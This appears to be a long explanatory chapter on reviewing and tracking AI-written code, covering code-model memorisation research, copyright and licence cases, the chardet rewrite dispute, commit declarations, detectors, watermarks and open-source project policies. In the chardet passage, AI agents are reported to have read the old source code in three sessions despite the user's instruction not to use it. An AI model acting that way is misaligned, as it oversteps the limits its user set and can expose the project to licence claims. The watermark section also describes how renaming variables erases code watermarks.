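After a five-day week, 10,000 lines are still unread, and the team would need another week to read them even if the agents wrote no more code. To keep up, every programmer would have to review code for four hours a day or read twice as fast as careful reading allows. An automated reviewer can flag code to examine, but it does not make people read faster, and someone has to investigate its false alarms.

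### A review procedure scaled to risk

The team can use its limited time better by making changes easier to review and reading the riskiest ones most closely:

1. Keep each change small and give it one purpose. An agent that repairs a bug should not reorganise the surrounding code in the same pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites evidence that maintainers merge larger agent changes less often.
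2. Have the person who requested the change state its intent in a few sentences, including what must not happen. For `cancel_booking`, this would include the rule about who may cancel a booking. A model's summary of its own code is a poor substitute, because it may describe the mistake as if it were intended.
3. Base some tests on that statement, and have a person or a different model write them without seeing the new code.
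4. Run the tests and the automated security checks before asking anyone to read the code. An automated reviewer can comment at this stage too, but its approval should not replace a person's.
5. Choose the level of human review according to the harm that a mistake could cause, as in the table below.
6. Name a person who is responsible for the change. This person must be able to explain how it works and must deal with any problems after the merge. If nobody can explain it, the team should simplify or rewrite it first.

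| Risk | Examples | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording on a page | One person checks the purpose, the list of changed files and the test results |
| Medium | Ordinary features and repairs | One person reads every changed line |
| High | Logins and permissions, input from users, new dependencies, payments | Two people read every changed line, and at least one of them knows that part of the project |

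Reviewers should pay particular attention to three kinds of high-risk code. For authentication and permissions, they should ask what a logged-in user could do to someone else's data. For input handling, they should follow the user's text to every place the program uses it, such as a database query, a file name or a log. For dependencies, they should ask why the project needs the new package and whether the team has approved it. A change that looks low-risk may alter one of these, so whoever sorts the changes should check the list of files rather than rely on the title.

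With the same ten hours of review a day, two people could spend a total of four hours on one high-risk pull request, and others could spend another four on two medium-risk ones. That would leave two hours for seven low-risk changes, or about 17 minutes each. If two of the day's ten pull requests were high-risk, they alone would take eight hours, and the team would have to leave some of the others for later or have its agents open fewer pull requests.

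## Copying from training code, and licences

Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. A team that merges such a passage may break a licence it has never seen, because reviewers can rarely tell from reading code whether it was copied.

### How researchers test for memorisation

To test whether a model can reproduce a passage from its training data, researchers usually give it the beginning of the passage and generate the rest by choosing the most likely token at each step. If the result matches the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

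A match does not always mean that the model has memorised a particular file. Suppose that the training data contains these lines:

```python
with open(path) as f:
    for line in f:
        line = line.strip()
```

Given the first two lines, many code models would generate the third, because programmers constantly remove the spaces around a line after reading it. A model could do so without having seen this file. Now suppose that the data also contains part of a village hall's booking program:

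```python
# Fixed at the March meeting. The brass band pays half.
HOURLY = {"hall": 14.50, "back room": 6.25, "kitchen": 3.75}
```

If the model receives the comment and `HOURLY = {` and then generates the same rooms and prices, it almost certainly learned them from this file or a copy of it. Even if it already had the room names and guessed each of the three prices from 100 plausible ones, it would get all three right only about once in a million attempts.

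### What StarCoder2 reproduces

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, ran this test on StarCoder2, whose training data is open to inspection. They took 1,000 passages from Java files in The Stack v2, gave the models between 100 and 250 tokens of each, and checked whether they generated the next 50 exactly. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test with the same passages:

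| Model | Before fine-tuning, 100 tokens given | Before, 250 tokens given | After fine-tuning, 100 tokens given | After, 250 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 38.9% | 48.3% | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| 7B | 39.5% | 49.8% | 11.6% | 17.8% |
| 15B | 45.5% | 54.9% | 15.5% | 23.5% |

The larger models reproduced more, and all of them reproduced more when given a longer beginning. The researchers tested only passages with more than three duplicates in the training data, which models memorise more easily, so these figures do not show that StarCoder2 can reproduce half of its training data. Such passages remain after near-duplicate files are removed because two files can share a long passage but differ in most other respects.

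Fine-tuning made the passages harder to extract but did not erase them all. The 7-billion-parameter model's extraction rate fell to 1.5% after one pass through the new files and rose to 11.0% after the second. The new files did not include the test passages, so the model must have retained some passages that it did not reproduce after the first pass.

Two of the researchers also sorted the passages by content and kept the 899 on which they agreed. These are the results for the largest model:

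| Content | Passages | Extracted before fine-tuning | Extracted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other data | 164 | 81% | 29% |
| Licence text | 124 | 76% | 12% |
| Program logic | 388 | 35% | 16% |
| Documentation | 173 | 30% | 9% |
| Tests | 50 | 8% | 8% |

The high rate for licence text is unsurprising, since thousands of files begin with the same notice. Data is a greater concern because it can include values that nobody could guess, like the hall's prices. The memorised passages also included many names, email addresses and GitHub links.

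To measure the effect of duplication, Salerno and colleagues turned to the fine-tuning files, where they could count the copies of each passage. The table gives the largest model's results with 100 tokens of each passage:

| Copies in the fine-tuning files | Extracted before fine-tuning | Extracted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

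A second copy made a large difference, so a company that fine-tunes a model on private code should remove duplicates first. It should also assume that people who can use the model may be able to extract some of the code.

The middle column serves as a control because the original StarCoder2 should not have seen the fine-tuning files. They came from copyleft projects that BigCode had excluded, and the dataset's creators had removed near-duplicates of files in The Stack. The model still completed 30.0% of the most repeated passages. Salerno and colleagues suggest that Java's repetitive structure may be part of the reason, and some copied text probably slipped through the filtering. The same model completed 45.5% of the pretraining passages, and much of that figure may also come from predictable text. Subtracting one rate from the other would not give the true amount of memorisation, because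 the two sets contain different mixtures of content.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models memorise more of their fine-tuning data, but their figures support this only for passages with more than three copies. For passages with one to three copies, fine-tuning raised the extraction rate most in the largest model.

Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on the leading models of 2026 because the developers do not publish their training data. There is still evidence that these models memorise code. For example, Claude Fable 5 copied code word for word in the LSCBench study, and GPT-5.2 recalled a SWE-bench repair. Neither case shows how often models reproduce memorised code in ordinary work.

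### What licences require

Leaving copyleft code out of the training data does not solve the licence problem. Judge Miller (2026) explains in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that attribution is one of the most common conditions of open-source licences. Anyone who copies or adapts the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. The permissive MIT licence, for example, requires its notice in every copy or substantial portion of the software. A model that reproduces a function from an MIT-licensed file normally omits the notice.

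Copyleft code is a greater risk because its conditions are stricter. Some of it remains even in filtered collections such as The Stack v2. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that copyleft code in training data could lead to widespread licence violations in generated code.

Asking the model for the licence is unreliable because the model predicts the name of a licence like any other text and does not look up the file that a passage came from. The LiCoEval benchmark evaluates models on licence compliance. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that looks for the likely origin and licence of code after a model has generated it.

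### Tracing a passage to its source

A programmer who uses StarCoder2 can look for the source in its training data. Suppose that the model generates the hall's price list:

1. The programmer chooses the most distinctive part, such as the comment about the brass band, and enters it in BigCode's full-text search.
2. If the search finds a match, the programmer notes the file's Software Heritage identifier. This begins with `swh:1:cnt:` and continues with 40 characters computed from the file's contents.
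3. The programmer opens that identifier in the Software Heritage archive. The archived file is exactly the one in the training data, even if the project has since changed or disappeared.
4. The programmer reads the licence in the file and its project, then looks for older copies elsewhere, since the project that The Stack v2 names may itself have copied the file.
5. The team then either follows the licence's conditions or replaces the passage.

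A failed search is weaker evidence than a match, because the model may have changed a name or a comment and kept the rest.

With Code Llama or a closed model, the programmer can still search public code, but a match is harder to interpret. The model may have copied that file, copied another version of it, or generated a common solution independently. This matters because copyright forbids copying but not independent creation. If no public file matches, the code could still come from non-public training data.

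### What similarity filters do

Some tools, such as GitHub Copilot's optional duplication-detection feature, automatically compare generated code with public code. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, programmers who sued GitHub alleged that with this feature off, a user could receive an identical match of 150 characters.

A filter of this kind can stop long, exact copies, but its threshold is a compromise. The two lines of the hall's program contain 116 characters, so a filter that only looks for matches of 150 or more would let them through. A much lower threshold would flag common idioms that nobody needs permission to use. Renaming a variable can also break an exact match, and the filter cannot compare the output with code missing from its index. The filter is worth switching on, but a suggestion that passes may still be subject to licence conditions.

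### Whether training infringes

Copyright law raises three separate questions: whether training on a work infringes its copyright, whether a particular output does, and who owns the output. A court could find the training lawful and still find that a program the model wrote is an illegal copy.

In the United States, the argument over training is mainly about fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

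In 2025, federal trial judges in California ruled for AI developers on fair use in two cases about books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The most important appeal ruling so far went the other way. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine and trained it on question-and-answer memos written using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

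Madigan (2026) sees the decision as a warning to developers of generative models in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The comparison is limited because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing judgments and did not generate text.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling on fair use and merger. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect writing if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger is particularly relevant to software because a short function often has only a few sensible forms. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked the full court to reconsider.

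A larger case pending in New York combines a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, some of which also name Microsoft. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide the fair use question without a trial, and he had not ruled by 11 November. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers argue that the companies copied works without a licence, to make products that compete with the originals.

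Outside groups and experts filed 56 briefs. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that training is not transformative and harms an existing market for training licences. It adds that the deliberate use of pirated copies should count heavily against the developers. In his brief, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues that training is highly transformative and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. He formally supports neither side.

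Sag also argues that courts should judge a model by what it generates under realistic conditions. This would affect how much weight courts give to extraction experiments. Someone who gives StarCoder2 250 tokens of a file usually has the file already, so an extraction rate of 54.9% is weak evidence of what an ordinary user receives. But the experiment shows that the model retains the passages it reproduced.

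The case concerns books, news articles and similar material, so a decision may not settle the question for code. Open-source authors usually give their code away on conditions instead of selling it, so they might find it harder to show lost sales. Their main complaint is often the loss of attribution. Both sides can draw on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use. The Copyright Alliance argues that this precedent does not fit AI training.

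### European rulings on memorisation

On 31 July 2026 a regional court in Munich treated memorisation as copying. GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians, had sued the song generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorising them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and generating the outputs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that Suno may no longer generate close imitations of the six songs without permission. Suno must also pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

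The Munich court reasoned that a model contains a copy if people can get the original out of it. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which holds a song even though compression discards some of the sound. AI companies have long argued that their models hold no copies of the training works, and a British court accepted a version of this argument in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The Freelance describes the two rulings as directly contradictory.

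If other courts applied the Munich reasoning to software, anyone who distributed a model's weights could also be distributing copies of the code it had memorised. Open-source licences would allow some of that copying if the distributor met their conditions. The training claim might turn out differently for code, because the court found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, whereas anyone can download a public repository.

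### Whether an output infringes

*Doe v. GitHub* is the best-known American case about generated code. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that Copilot sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the licence terms. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits the removal of copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice.

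According to Contreras (2026), the trial court rejected this claim because the output was not identical to the programmers' code. The programmers argued in their *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) that the law does not require an identical copy, and that the companies had intentionally removed the information from the licensed code.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Miller accepted that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But by their own description, Copilot created new works that had never contained the copyright information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The programmers also argued that the companies removed the information during training, but the court refused to consider this argument because they had not properly preserved it.

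Supporters of the decision say that the programmers wanted to stretch a narrow law. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the decision a win for internet users and programmers. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief against the claim. CCIA, an industry association that also backed the companies, argues in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that the opposite result could have exposed ordinary users to lawsuits whenever new code resembled old code. It acknowledges that generated code can still infringe copyright, and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

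The ruling therefore does not make it safe to publish copied code. It did not decide whether training on public code is fair use or whether any particular output infringes copyright. Two breach-of-contract claims also remain. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* explains that these concern violations of open-source licences, which is closer to what most affected programmers object to.

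In an ordinary infringement case, the owner has to show that someone copied protected expression. A distinctive passage can prove copying even if copyright does not protect the passage itself. The hall's prices would reveal their source, but US copyright does not protect facts such as prices, and the comment is probably too short to be protected. A long function with an unusual structure would make a stronger case. In the United States, people can infringe copyright without knowing they copied anything, so a team can be liable for publishing a passage that its model had memorised.

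### Rewriting software under a new licence

A model can also help someone reimplement an existing program to escape its licence. This practice led to a public dispute in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim published chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that kept it out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard, its longtime maintainer, used Claude to rewrite it and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence.

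*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) sets out both positions. Pilgrim said that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had worked with the old code for years, so their rewrite was not a "clean room" implementation, in which the people who write the new program have never seen the old one. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce an independent work. He said he had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to use LGPL code, and found almost no similarity between the versions.

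In his later account, *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard acknowledges that chardet was in Claude's training data and that copies of Claude working on parts of the task read old source code in three sessions, despite his instructions. He says they saw only the library's public interface and files he had mostly written himself. Three measures of similarity showed almost no overlap, and he describes the new architecture as fundamentally different.

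Low textual similarity does not prove independence. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would look very different from the original, but most people would consider it a derived work. Blanchard has better evidence in the fact that the program works differently. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that version 7.0.0 is up to 41 times faster than version 6.0.0 and identifies encodings correctly in 96.8% of 2,179 test files, 2.3 points more than before. A plain translation would probably not improve accuracy.

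Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, also saw no basis for requiring that licence. He said that, to his knowledge, nobody had identified protected material from the code's earlier versions in the new one (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). That is the right test, and on the published evidence Blanchard has the stronger case. But Fontana was not giving a formal legal opinion, and only a court could settle the dispute.

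Corbet warns that more people will remove licence conditions this way if the change stands, and that the same method could undermine other kinds of software licence. The Bun and Copilot rewrites did not raise this problem, because in each case a company was rewriting its own software. A team that wants to replace someone else's program should prevent the agent from accessing the old source and save the full record of the agent's work. These precautions cannot remove what the model learned in training, so the team also needs to compare both the structure and the wording of the two programs.

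### Who owns generated code

US copyright requires a human author. If a model writes a program and nobody contributes much beyond a short request, the program may have no copyright owner. A provider's terms may give the user all rights in the output, but the provider cannot transfer a copyright that does not exist. The program may still infringe someone else's copyright if it contains their code.

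This uncertainty matters most to people who want to control what others do with their code. A copyleft licence depends on copyright, so its conditions may be unenforceable for code that nobody owns. The uncertainty matters less for very permissive licences, which have few conditions to enforce. For example, the later version of the chardet changelog lists version 7.0.0 under the 0BSD licence, which does not require attribution.

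Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies have begun to document what their engineers contribute, keep people involved in valuable projects and rely more on trade secrets. Trade secret protection does not require a human author, but it covers only code that the company keeps confidential, so it does not help open-source projects.

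## Recording and detecting which code a model wrote

Readers can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote a program, so a team that wants to know later has to record it when the code is written. Reviewers can use the record to see which changes need extra tests and who will answer questions about them. After a licence complaint, the team can use it to find which model produced the disputed passage. Developers who collect training data may also want to exclude generated code, because a new model could learn an older model's mistakes from it.

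A record also helps when a model turns out to make a particular mistake often, because the team can then search for everything that model wrote. Linux kernel developers debated keeping such records in 2025. According to the news site LWN, Kees Cook at first opposed naming tools in a standard line of each change, but later accepted that this would help find all the changes made with one tool.

### Declarations in the commit

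Programmers save their work as commits, each of which combines a set of changes with a message. The simplest declaration is a line at the end of that message:

```text
Let users cancel their own bookings

Only an administrator or the person who made a booking may cancel it.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5
Signed-off-by: Maria Keller <maria@example.org>
```

The `Assisted-by` line follows the format that the Linux kernel project first adopted, which is the tool's name followed by the model version. Keller uses the last line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that she has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence.

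Some agents add a declaration automatically. Claude Code, for example, names Claude as a co-author by default, though users can turn this off. Someone who copies a function from a chat window has to remember to add the declaration.

Declarations can also be lost when a team combines a pull request's commits into one, because whoever combines them can rewrite the message. If someone copies a file into another project, its commit history usually isn't copied with it. A maintainer may also remove the declaration on purpose. When Brauner (2026) proposed a simpler tag format for the kernel in *coding-assistants*, the documentation maintainer Jonathan Corbet replied that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them.

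It is also unclear how much help a contributor should declare. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation*, a developer asked whether the tag should cover both a patch written from a single prompt and one that a person had carefully reviewed. A project also cannot enforce its rule. A participant in the thread *coding-assistants* pointed out that contributors can deny using a model, and nobody can prove otherwise.

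### Guessing from style

A detector is a classifier that estimates from the code alone whether a model wrote it. Researchers train it on programs written by people and by models, and it learns differences in naming, comments and layout. Its accuracy depends heavily on how closely new code resembles those examples.

Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, found that existing detectors performed poorly and did not generalise well. Their own best classifier reached an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100; the score falls when a detector misses generated code or wrongly flags human code. For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million samples, including output from 43 models. Detectors trained on a narrow range of code did badly on other languages and kinds of program. Code from models prompted or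 trained to write more like a person fooled most of the detectors, but adding a few such examples to a detector's training data largely fixed this. Detectors therefore need regular retraining and will always be weakest on the newest models.

Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when few files are generated. Suppose that it catches 90% of generated files and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and that a team runs it on 1,000 files:

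| Generated files | Correctly flagged | Human files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

In the first case, almost three-quarters of the accusations would be false. A flag may justify a polite question to the contributor, but it is not strong enough evidence to reject a change or accuse someone of breaking a rule.

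### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while the model generates text. In a well-known method from 2023, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide all possible next tokens at random into two groups, often called green and red. It then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. Human text should contain about half. If a passage of 200 tokens has 130, the result is

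(130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.2

standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 passages.

Code leaves little room for a watermark because so many of its tokens are nearly fixed. In the earlier example of the list function, the model gave the correct token `l` a probability of 0.85 and the faulty `range` 0.12. A typical watermark multiplies the weight of every green token by about 7.4. If `range` is green, `l` is red, and the remaining probability is split evenly between green and red tokens, the probability of `range` rises from 0.12 to about 0.48.

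As a remedy, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Who Wrote this Code?* to add and count the watermark only where the model is uncertain. Suppose a function has 60 tokens, of which 44 were nearly fixed and 16 uncertain. If 22 of the fixed tokens and 14 of the uncertain ones are green, the total is 36 of 60, which human code would reach about 8% of the time. Counting only the uncertain tokens gives 14 of 16, which human code would reach about once in 480 functions. This is much better evidence, but a detector using that threshold would still produce about two false alarms in a project with 1,000 human-written functions.

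Ordinary editing weakens the pattern further. A formatter changes spaces, line breaks and quotation marks, and renaming a variable changes every occurrence of it. Each change also affects the next token, because whether a token is green or red depends on the token before it. If edits scramble half of the 16 uncertain tokens, the green count will typically fall from 14 to 11, which human code reaches about one time in ten. In *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024) found that renaming variables or inserting unused code could effectively erase a watermark without changing how the program worked.

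A watermark also requires whoever runs the model to cooperate. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave it out.

### How much code models write

A detector that is unreliable for single files can still give a useful estimate for a large collection, as long as its error rates are known. If it catches 90% of generated files, wrongly flags 5% of human ones and flags 30.5% overall, the generated share is

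(30.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 30%

The estimate becomes inaccurate when the detector's error rates change. If the detector catches only 70% of a newer model's files, it will flag 24.5% of all files, and the same formula will give 23% instead of the true 30%.

In the best-known measurement of this kind, published in *Science* in 2026, Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise generated Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 GitHub users. They estimated that by around the beginning of 2025, models were writing 29% of the Python functions in code from programmers in the United States, compared with 12% in China. They also estimated that this use of AI had raised the number of commits by 3.6%. The figures cover only public Python code and predate most of the agents now in use.

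According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) made during the development of Linux kernel 7.3 had an `Assisted-by` tag declaring AI use. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Someone who uses a model may still write most patches by hand, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many contributors left the tag out.

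Companies report higher figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2026 he put the share at 75%. Google can observe its own programmers' tools, so it may well have better data than outside researchers. But it also sells coding models, and its figures depend on whether it counts lines that programmers accepted and then rewrote.

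### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The kernel project introduced its tag in early 2026 and gave it up within the year. The first objection was to naming models, which Brauner argued gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026) in *Documentation*, noted that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. By September, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* called for only `Assisted-by: LLM`, plus the names of any specialised analysis tools.

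Others wanted to drop the tag altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, opposed this in July because he wanted a signal that someone had used a language model, whichever one it was (quoted in Koolstra, *Documentation*, 2026). He later changed his mind, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

On 8 October, about 30 leading developers met in Prague and agreed to abandon the tag. Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never read the rule, while others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Few maintainers asked about AI use. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, worried that a mandatory tag might discourage people from using the tools. He argued that contributors should understand their code, whichever tools they used.

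By early November, the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document no longer included the requirement. It still prohibits AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, because only a human can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the change must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which the decision left in place, ask contributors to describe the tools and prompts they used, which parts of the change the tools affected, and how they tested it. The guidelines don't apply to small conveniences such as correcting spelling or completing a name. Maintainers may treat a generated change like any other, ask for more tests or reject it.

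The guidelines ask for this information in both the commit message and the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches. The Prague meeting preferred the cover letter alone. The letter is enough for reviewers and has room for more detail than a tag, but it does not become part of the code's history. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced a serious defect. This is a fair criticism of the new arrangement, though the tag was not much help either, because it appeared on only a tenth of the changes and its absence was little evidence that no model had been used.

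### Gentoo and QEMU

Gentoo, a version of Linux that users largely compile themselves, took the opposite approach. In April 2024 its council banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing the uncertain copyright status of the output, its poor quality, and ethical concerns about how companies build and run the models. The ban has no end date, but the council can reconsider it for a tool that avoids all three problems.

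QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, banned model-generated code in June 2025, mainly for legal reasons. Its developers doubted that contributors could credibly certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) for code whose origin they did not know. The ban covered any contribution believed to contain or derive from generated content, but programmers could still use models for research and debugging.

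*QEMU relaxes policy on AI-generated contributions* (Bonzini, May 2026) proposed allowing AI-generated tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. Bonzini considered the legal risk lower than before because other projects had accepted such code without serious legal trouble. Code that much of QEMU depends on would still need a maintainer's agreement in advance, because it would be hard to remove if someone later made a copyright claim. The limits were also meant to keep reviewing manageable. Contributors would add a line beginning `AI-used-for:`. Bonzini deliberately made this different from the usual tag, because a contributor who used it had probably read the policy.

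The proposal had apparently not taken effect by August, when QEMU's *Code provenance* still had the title that Bonzini wanted to change.

| Project | Generated code | Declaration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person understands it and takes responsibility | Expected in the cover letter, no special tag | Understanding matters more than the tool |
| Gentoo | Banned | – | Copyright, quality and ethics |
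| QEMU | Banned, with a proposal to allow low-risk changes | `AI-used-for:` under the proposal | Contributors may be unable to certify its origin |

A ban on model-written code is no easier to enforce than a rule that contributors must declare it. A ban mainly affects honest contributors, but it also gives maintainers a simple reason to refuse obviously generated work without a long review.

### What the law requires

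The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a mark on generated code. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

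The article does not mention source code. Code is text, so a literal reading would include it. But the Act's stated reason for the marking duty is the risk of deception, such as misinformation and impersonation, which has little to do with a function in a booking system. The Act also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. That exception might cover completing a line but probably not writing a whole application. A company that offers a coding model in the EU should get legal advice on whether the duty applies. The duty falls on the provider of the system, so a programmer who only uses one does not have to label each commit.

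California's law on marking generated content covers images, video and audio but not text.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, has more practical consequences for most software companies. It does not distinguish between human-written and generated code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties begin, they will also have to assess a product's security risks, take care when choosing third-party components, list at least its direct dependencies in a machine-readable file, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. Open-source software that is not supplied commercially is largely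 exempt.

None of these duties requires a company to record which model wrote a function. But a company with 24 hours to send its first warning can investigate a flaw more easily if it knows who is responsible for the code and which other changes came from the same model.

### The minimum record

For each change, a team should record five things:

- the model and its version
- the tool in which the model ran, with its version
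- the date, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name
- the person responsible for the change
- the checks that the team ran, and their results

The commit message is the best place for this, because every full copy of the project's history includes it. For the booking example, the record might look like this:

```text
Model: Claude Opus 5.5
Tool: Claude Code (version in the session log)
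Generated: 2026-12-03
Responsible: Maria Keller
Checks: 41 tests passed; another user's cancellation refused;
  static analyser gave no warnings
```

The tool can fill in the first three lines automatically, so people don't have to remember to do it. The prompts and the log of the agent's session are long and may contain passwords or customer data, so the team can store them separately under the commit's identifier.

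Changes written without a model need a line too, such as `Model: none`. Otherwise, nobody can tell a human-written change from one whose author forgot to record the model. At the Prague meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a `Not-assisted-by` tag for the kernel, and Arnd Bergmann replied that it would help him decide which contributors to spend time on.
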